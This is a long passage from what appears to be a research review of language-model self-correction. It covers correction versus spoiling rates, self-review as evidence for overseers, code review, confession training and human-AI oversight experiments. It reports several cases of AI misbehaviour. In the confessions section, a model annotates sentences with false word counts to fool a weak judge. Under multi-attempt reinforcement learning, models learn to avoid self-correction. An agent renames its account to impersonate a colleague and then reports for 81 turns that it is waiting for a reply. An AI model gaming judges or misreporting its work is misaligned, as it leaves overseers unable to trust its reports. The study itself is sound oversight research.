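Liu and Meng derived the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026) and measured both rates for seven models on three sets of questions. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. The 0.5% boundary is specific to these models and questions, because a model with a lower starting accuracy or a higher correction rate could spoil a larger share of its right answers without losing accuracy overall.

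Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it. The share of right answers it spoiled fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A single review that spoils 2% of right answers can't lower accuracy by more than two points, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. The result is good evidence that spoiling caused the loss, but not that the new prompt made the model better at finding mistakes, because a review that changed almost nothing would also leave accuracy about where it started. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can keep review from lowering accuracy, but that a real gain needs a higher correction rate, which probably takes training.

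In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, the effect of review also depended heavily on the prompt and the task. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. When Zhang compared five review prompts on BoolQ, all five lowered the average accuracy of 11 models. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and the more forceful ones increased the spoiling of right answers more than the correction of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after review. It never gave a verdict in favour of changing an answer, and the system treated unclear verdicts as decisions to keep the draft.

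A system could also review only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained programs to identify these answers using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, reviewing every answer raised a Qwen coding model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and reviewing only the selected answers eliminated the gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every program was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

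### Why later reviews do less

If both rates stayed the same, repeated reviews would move accuracy towards a fixed level. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the accuracy after *t* reviews as

*a*ₜ = *U* − *α*ᵗ(*U* − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the starting accuracy and *U* is the level that accuracy approaches. With constant rates, *U* = *c* / (*c* + *s*) and *α* = 1 − *c* − *s*. In the example with 2% spoiling, *U* is 90.9%, so any number of reviews would add less than a point to the original 90%. With 5% spoiling, accuracy would sink towards 80%.

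Even this is too optimistic about corrections, because the first review removes the mistakes that are easiest for the model to see. Suppose that 10 of a model's 20 mistakes are slips, which a review fixes 60% of the time, and 10 are misreadings, which it fixes 2% of the time. The first review corrects 31% of the mistakes. The second corrects only 19% of the rest, and the third about 10%, because most of the slips are already fixed. About 10 mistakes remain after three reviews, nearly all of them misreadings. Fewer than 7 would remain if every review corrected 31%.

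Spoiling can also get worse in a loop that stops when the model approves an answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested such a loop on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In later rounds, the models became much worse at recognising right answers. This may be partly a selection effect, because a right answer can only appear in a later round if the model has already rejected at least one answer.

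On average over the rounds, a single check made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. By the formula, review at these rates raises accuracy only if the model is initially right less than about 36% of the time. Samanta and colleagues also ran nine checks per answer and compared revising when any, most or all of them reported an error. The two rates rose and fell together across these rules, and the break-even accuracy stayed between 27% and 37%.

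A simple stopping rule that restored the model's first answer whenever the loop ended without an approval worked better, turning the average loss into a gain at nearly every round. Loops ended this way when the rounds ran out or when the model reported an error it then couldn't locate, and by then the model had often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The same selection may apply to strong models' mistakes from the start, because these models have already avoided the easy ones. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested this idea on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of them and corrected 5 of its 30 mistakes (16.7%) in one review. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its 168 mistakes, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1% of its 148. These differences could be chance, because DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes. The gap after up to three rounds is less likely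 to be chance, with 20.0% corrected for DeepSeek, 67.9% for GPT-3.5 and 60.8% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Li's explanation is that 77% of DeepSeek's mistakes were misreadings of the problem or errors in logic, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's. But the models classified their own mistakes, so the evidence is weak, and all three models are old. If the pattern holds more widely, a strong model is hard to improve by review for two reasons: it needs a higher ratio of corrections to spoilings, and its remaining mistakes are harder to correct.

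### New information

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, when developers have trained a model for it on a large scale, or when the task is unusually well suited to it. External feedback has the clearest effect. An answer key, which the early self-correction experiments used, prevents a model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested improved by 20% to 40% when a key identified their mistakes, but mostly made their answers worse when they had to judge them on their own.

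Text from outside doesn't always contain useful information, though. Reitich had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve the same 500 arithmetic problems and then solve them again, each with the other's working in its context. Mistral improved from 34.6% to 85.2%, correcting 263 of its 327 mistakes and replacing only 10 right answers with wrong ones. Llama fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after reading the weaker model's work. It corrected 32 of its 81 mistakes but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones.

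The same problem appeared in programming when Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material that Mistral had written to help. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment couldn't show whether the material would have helped to repair broken ones. It does show that a model's spoiling rate can change with its context.

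### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Stav and colleagues tested whether review works where checking is easy. Their tasks included the Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles described earlier, a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. They published each outcome as a share of all questions, and the two rates can be calculated from those shares. The table gives the rates in percent, using only the open-ended part of BBEH.

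| Model | SAT, corrected | SAT, spoiled | BBEH, corrected | BBEH, spoiled | HLE, corrected | HLE, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 0 | 14 | 24 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 0.5 | 22 | 7 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 0.7 | 24 | 25 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 | 16 | 27 |

"Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in HLE. Its 100% correction rate on SAT is based on only the 3% of puzzles it first got wrong.

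On the logic puzzles, the models corrected a large share of their wrong answers and spoiled almost none of their right ones, as expected when a model can check a solution line by line. Accuracy also rose for every model on the other two tests, but for a different reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled 77% of its right answers on HLE, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to lose. Its second answers were not much more likely to be right when the first had been right, so the review was closer to guessing again than to checking.

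Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task were to verify. Tasks with higher ratings gained more from review, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation between gains from review and how much reasoning a task needed was 0.54. These ratings are models' judgments, and the experiment didn't test whether using the same amount of computation to generate fresh answers would have helped as much as review.

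In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models also changed clues, but their scores rose, so revising without a clear way to check the answer does not always lower the score.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found a similar difference between tasks when models only had to accept or reject answers. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60 of 100 answers are right and a checker accepts 48 of those and 16 of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest for logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics, and smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes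 much the same knowledge as giving it.

The form of the answer may also matter. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with up to five rounds of review. The questions covered ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions. With multiple choice, the models seldom changed their answers, so they kept right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. They changed more of their open-ended answers. Early changes often helped, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

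Fixed answer options don't reliably make a model's answers stable, although Rahmani and colleagues suggest that they keep the model from drifting away from the question. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on multiple-choice questions. In the BBEH results, four of the five models switched between right and wrong more often on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. The two groups contained different questions, which weakens that comparison, but the evidence from Rahmani and colleagues is also limited to two sets of questions and models from 2025 or earlier.

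### Keeping the draft out of view

Experiments on contextual drag found that a wrong draft makes later answers more likely to repeat its errors, so hiding the draft should raise the correction rate. The best evidence for this is that models corrected more facts in lists and biographies when they checked them without seeing the draft. However, in the Cross-Context Review experiment, a single review in a new session was not clearly better than an ordinary review. Hiding a draft also hides the parts that were right.

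Samanta and colleagues tried to remove only the faulty part of a model's reasoning. The model writes its reasoning as separate steps, names the first step it judges wrong, and starts again from the step before it. When the part it kept was free of errors, the model reached the right answer two to four times as often as when the first error was still in the context. Models kept an error-free opening about 60% to 80% of the time when they wrote separate steps, compared with 30% to 45% when they wrote continuous text.

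Some of the difference in success may be because errors are easier to locate in easier problems. The location of the first error is also uncertain, because Samanta and colleagues took it from the judgements of three other models, and all three agreed only 51% of the time. In these runs, the model also already had the information that its answer was wrong.

A reviewer can also solve the problem again instead of examining the draft. If it misreads the question both times, its two answers can agree and still be wrong. *S²R* (2025) compared the two approaches for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. When the model solved the problem again, it recognised 87.3% of its right first answers and 67.0% of its wrong ones. When it looked for confirmation without solving the problem again, it recognised 77.3% and 78.2%. Solving again was more accurate over all checks (80.1% against 65.7%) but caught fewer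 of the wrong first answers.

### A reviewer with different errors

Lu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for using a different model as the checker. Verifier gains were largest when the checker judged answers from another family of models, smaller when both models came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. The more closely the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

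One weakness is that a strong model checking its own work has less room for improvement. If it is right 95% of the time, no checker can raise its accuracy by more than five percentage points. Its few mistakes are also likely to be on hard problems, where any checker would struggle. The experiment on medical images did adjust for how easy each model's errors were to accept, and models still favoured their own errors.

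However, Song's test of reviewers from different companies couldn't separate the effect of a different viewpoint from that of a better reviewer, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Llama's losses after reading Mistral's working show that a different but weaker second model can make results worse. A second model is therefore most promising when it is at least as capable as the first and its answers are measurably different.

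### Training a model to revise

If prompts mainly keep models from spoiling correct answers, training might raise the correction rate. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early effort, SCoRe, which trained Gemini 1.5 Flash over two attempts at each problem. In ten successive attempts at mathematics problems, the untrained model never beat its first attempt, and a version trained to imitate corrections stopped improving after the second. The model trained with SCoRe improved slightly beyond the second attempt and then levelled off.

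The design of the reward mattered because, with standard reinforcement learning over several attempts, the model learned not to correct itself. It could earn the reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), later work such as *S²R* supports using reinforcement learning rather than imitation to make self-correction usable.

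Some successors reward the change between answers more directly. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the highest score for correcting a wrong answer and the lowest for spoiling a right one. It also scores a needless revision of a right answer below a failed attempt to fix a wrong one. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains a model to revise, then to produce the improved answer at the first attempt. This fits the earlier finding that training on reflections mostly improves first answers.

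A model can get better at first answers without getting better at judging when to change them. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B objections to their answers, mostly from other models. When the model was right and the objection was wrong, Qwen ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the objection was right, Qwen accepted it or otherwise reached the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. These high correction rates came largely from the models' tendency to give in to objections, whether right or wrong. Training with SCoRe improved their first answers but left them about as likely as before to abandon right ones.

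Abbasloo and Cheng therefore trained the models to handle disagreement. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the objection is sound and answers again. It is rewarded for right answers and correct judgments, and penalized equally for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid objection. Against 11 strong models, the share of right answers that Qwen gave up was about 25 percentage points lower on average than with the other versions, and the share that Gemma gave up was about 36 points lower. The models' first answers remained as accurate as before, and the benefit extended to opponents that were not used in training. As with training for debate, the models learned to use an opposing argument, which an ordinary self-review may not supply.

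*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment by Wason. The player learns that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and tries to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. In the original game, the rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and get a yes, but that set fits both rules. Trying 1-2-3 would reveal the mistake, because it would also get a yes despite breaking the suspected rule.

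In all 11 combinations of model and thinking setting, the models proposed more examples that fitted their guess than examples that contradicted it. Prompts that encouraged them to consider opposites or an alternative rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six combinations with thinking switched on. The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models on moves made under the "opposites" prompt, so that the models would search this way without being told.

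The models then attempted mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, a model was told it was wrong and could try again, up to five times. Training on the number game raised the share of problems that the 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on the harder set, but both increases could be due to chance.

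Practice on a number game carried over to mathematics, which is encouraging, but the gain on AIME 2025 was only eight problems, and the scores include problems solved at the first attempt. More importantly, the model was told when it was wrong, and a right answer counted permanently, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The training may help a model find another approach once it has been told that its answer is wrong, but whether it helps a model detect its own errors is untested.

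### What carries over to newer models

The net-gain condition is arithmetic and holds for any model, but the measured rates generalize much less well from one model to another. The newest models tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and none of the experiments measured both rates in the strongest models of late 2026.

High spoiling rates are probably the least likely result to carry over to current systems. On the open-ended BBEH tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview spoiled 0.5% of its right answers, while the four weaker models spoiled between 7% and 25%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also lost much less accuracy than smaller models when given a wrong draft. Figures such as the 58.8% of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up when asked "Are you sure?" are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Still, GPT-5 lost accuracy in Liu and Meng's experiment, so review can make even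 a strong model less accurate.

It is less clear whether the mistakes strong models still make are hard to correct. Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected only 9% of its mistakes on the open-ended BBEH tasks, fewer than any of the weaker models, but 25% on the multiple-choice ones, more than three of the four weaker models. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that already checked their work while solving gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. Newer reasoning models probably check their work as Qwen3 does, which is another reason to expect little from an extra review.

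The benefits of training are the hardest to extrapolate to larger models. The results from Abbasloo and Cheng come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the gains in *Failing to Falsify* were already smaller and uncertain at 32 billion. Using a different model as the reviewer may also help less as models improve, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, although recent models are much better at finding errors.

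Stronger models don't always have high accuracy, because people give them harder problems. If a model gets 99% of school mathematics problems right, review improves its accuracy only when its correction rate is more than 99 times its spoiling rate. If it solves half of the research problems it is given, the correction rate only has to be higher than the spoiling rate. Review can therefore help more on the research problems, but only if the model can tell a sound solution from a flawed one, which may be as hard as finding the solution.

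## How much a model's approval of its own work is worth to an overseer

An overseer, the person or organisation that decides whether to accept a model's work, often learns only that a reviewer approved it. How much confidence this approval should add depends largely on how often the reviewer approves work that is wrong. AI companies now use such reviews for code, reports of misbehaviour and research, but have published few figures for this error rate.

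### Code written and reviewed by the same model

OpenAI's Codex coding system reviews every proposed change to the company's own code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, so it gets some external feedback. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

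These figures show how often developers acted on comments, but not how many faults the reviewer missed. The 64% of Codex changes without comments may have been sound, or the reviewer may have overlooked their faults. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more faults, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. In a test on known problems, the reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in Codex's. This could mean that the reviewer misses some of the same problems as the writer, or that the problems in Codex's code were harder to find. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged the test problems and people had confirmed them, so the test left out anything the earlier reviewer had missed.

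Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several Claude agents look for bugs and check one another's findings. The system raised the share of code changes at Anthropic that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't count the bugs the agents missed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one measured rate of missed problems. In a retrospective test, an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Those bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so they were probably harder to find than most. However, engineers had written that code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches its own mistakes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its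 codebase.

### Models trained to report their own misbehaviour

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of self-check, in which a system message asks the model for a "confession" after it has answered. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. In training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

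OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a judge that was bad at counting. When a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right, which could fool the judge. In its confession, the model admitted missing the word counts. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all such failures.

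*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares expected rewards to explain why a model might trick a judge about its answer but then confess honestly. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, trickery has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest one has a higher expected reward if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

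This argument applies to admissions of failure. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a report of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the answer itself. A confession that reports no failure is therefore a form of approval, and the overseer still needs to know how often such confessions are wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, so the share of failures that went unreported must be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, it would have left 22% of those failures unreported (4.4 / 20).

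Nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore seem better suited to revealing deliberate shortcuts than premise errors. In the coupon example, a model that misread the shop's terms could honestly report that it had followed them.

Barak and colleagues see an advantage in a model confessing in its original context, where it can draw on the reasoning and internal activity behind its answer. This should help a model report a shortcut it knew it was taking. But when the error is in a premise, the same context contains the mistake and the reasoning that supports it. They have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own conversations than on those of other models.

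### AI-led research judged by AI

AI companies also use models to judge whether AI agents have succeeded at research and engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures success rates with an AI classifier, using only tasks for which it could establish what happened. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still decide which results to pursue.

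Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether coding sessions succeed, and it judged that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive next step and asked Claude models to propose an alternative. A separate Claude judge, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. A model reviewing its own work ordinarily doesn't have that information.

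Neither company gives an error rate for its judge in these documents, and a lenient judge can make the reported success rate much higher than the true rate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 95% of the successes and 40% of the failures. The reported success rate would be 73% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40%).

Agents sometimes fail to use available evidence of a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

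In a separate run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Claude annotated the 95 runs, so some labels may be wrong. The sample also leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have noticed and fixed similar errors. The figures show that agents can miss their mistakes even when the evidence is in the context, but not how often they catch them.

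### What an approval adds

An approval is evidence, and its value can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer approves, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that it approves. Then

confidence after approval = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

Suppose that 70% of outputs are right and the reviewer approves 95% of the right ones. If it also approves 80% of the wrong ones, it approves 665 right and 240 wrong outputs in every thousand. An approved output is then right about 73% of the time, only slightly more than the original 70%. If the reviewer approves only 30% of the wrong outputs, an approved output is right about 88% of the time.

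Both of these rates are realistic for at least some models. Figures from the Self-Refine experiments imply that ChatGPT approved at least about three-quarters of its wrong math answers. When Llama-3.1-8B checked itself by solving math problems again, it approved about 33% of its wrong answers.

An objection from the lenient reviewer is much more informative than its approval, because an objection lowers confidence in an output by 33 points while approval raises it by about three. In every thousand outputs, the reviewer objects to 60 wrong ones and 35 right ones, so an output it rejects has only a 37% chance of being right.

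A second approval helps a good deal if the two reviews make independent mistakes, but much less if they share a context. Suppose that a second review in the same context approves 99% of the right outputs that the first approved, and 95% of the wrong ones. These figures are again illustrative, and show the chance that an output is right:

| Wrong outputs approved by one review | After one approval | After a second, independent approval | After a second approval in the same context |
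|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.5% | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| 30% | 88.1% | 95.9% | 88.5% |

A second review in the same context adds little because whatever led the first review to accept a wrong output, such as a false premise or self-attribution bias, is probably still there. A review in a new session or by a different model may be more independent, but the reviewer can still have the misconception that caused the mistake.

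### What self-review is good for

Self-review can help an overseer decide which outputs to check first, even when the model's approval is weak evidence that the rest are correct. The lenient reviewer in the example objects to 95 of every thousand outputs, and 60 of those 95 are wrong. An overseer who checked 95 outputs at random would find only about 28 mistakes.

Review by a model is cheap compared with a person's time. Anthropic says an average Claude Code review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and simpler reviews cost less. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer fixed it and later admitted they would not have noticed the problem.

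Checking can also take less computation than writing. In a study by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer caught many of the known serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens that writing the code took.

The general argument goes back at least to Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who wrote in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." The OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques and tested whether these helped people find flaws in summaries. People who saw eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

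Readers with the model's help might have written more critiques only because they accepted its bad suggestions. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the critiques from helped readers to be valid, almost the same as the 73% for readers who worked alone. This is good evidence that the model's critiques helped people notice real problems.

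Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear trend of explanation catching up with detection as models grew, which suggests that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of a critique. A written review with no complaints may therefore omit a problem that would show up in the probability the model assigns to the answer being flawed. These models are several generations old, so the size of any such gap today is uncertain.

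### Whether people make up the difference

A human reviewer could catch what a model misses, but help from a model may make that less likely. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, tested this by collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception and deciding whether an agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

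Some people worked without AI help. Others saw up to three answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short explanation, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third group worked with Gemini, which split each question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares accuracy with and without help.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
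|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people became more accurate on the questions the model got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so a gain of 7.3 points on those added about 4.8 points overall, while a loss of 16.1 points on the other 34.7% subtracted about 5.6. The loss matters more to an overseer, because a human check is meant to catch the model's mistakes. People's accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

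Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection test and 16% of the time in a test about which replies people prefer. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found the same wrong answer convincing.

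Differences between the participants may explain some of the results, because Shi and colleagues ran each form of help as a separate study and have no record of random assignment. They also classified questions by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but the advice people saw may have differed from that answer. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping people.

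Still, the results show why independent human judgement is valuable. Without help, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. The two models' errors also overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's. But the researchers' automatic methods for choosing between the human and AI answers did no better on average than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

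The results may differ from those of the 2022 experiment because people received a different kind of help. A critique points the reader to a possible fault, while a suggested answer gives the reader a conclusion to accept. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgement before they see any advice.

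People can also miss faults in an agent's work without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. An overseer's detection rate therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from their confidence.

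The result may depend on whether people or AI lead the work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers checked whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

### What an overseer should measure

The most useful figure is how often a model, acting as reviewer, approves wrong outputs that it produced in ordinary work. An overseer can collect outputs that tests, users or later incidents have shown to be wrong, and give them to the reviewer in the format and context of normal use. The test also needs correct outputs, because a reviewer that rejects everything would never approve a mistake. Planted errors are easier to collect, but the model may recognise them more readily than its own.

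A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer approves wrong outputs. If it approves 30 of 100 known wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 22% to 40%. With the other figures from the earlier example, an approved output could have an 85% to 91% chance of being right. The test also includes only mistakes that somebody found, and the reviewer may do worse on the rest.

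To measure the risk of accepting work that a model has approved, an overseer can thoroughly check a random sample of its approved outputs. The share found to be wrong is a direct estimate of that risk, so the overseer doesn't need to calculate it from other rates. The checks have to use information beyond the model's own account, such as tests written by someone else.

If the model also revises its work, the overseer should compare each answer before and after the review and count separately how many wrong answers became right, how many right answers became wrong, and how many wrong answers stayed wrong.

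The overseer should also report how often the model's review agrees with an outside check, separately for right and wrong outputs. If 90% of outputs are right, a reviewer that approves everything will agree with a perfect outside check 90% of the time, even though it catches no mistakes. For human reviewers, the overseer should likewise measure accuracy on the outputs the model got wrong, with and without the model's help, to see whether they still catch its mistakes.
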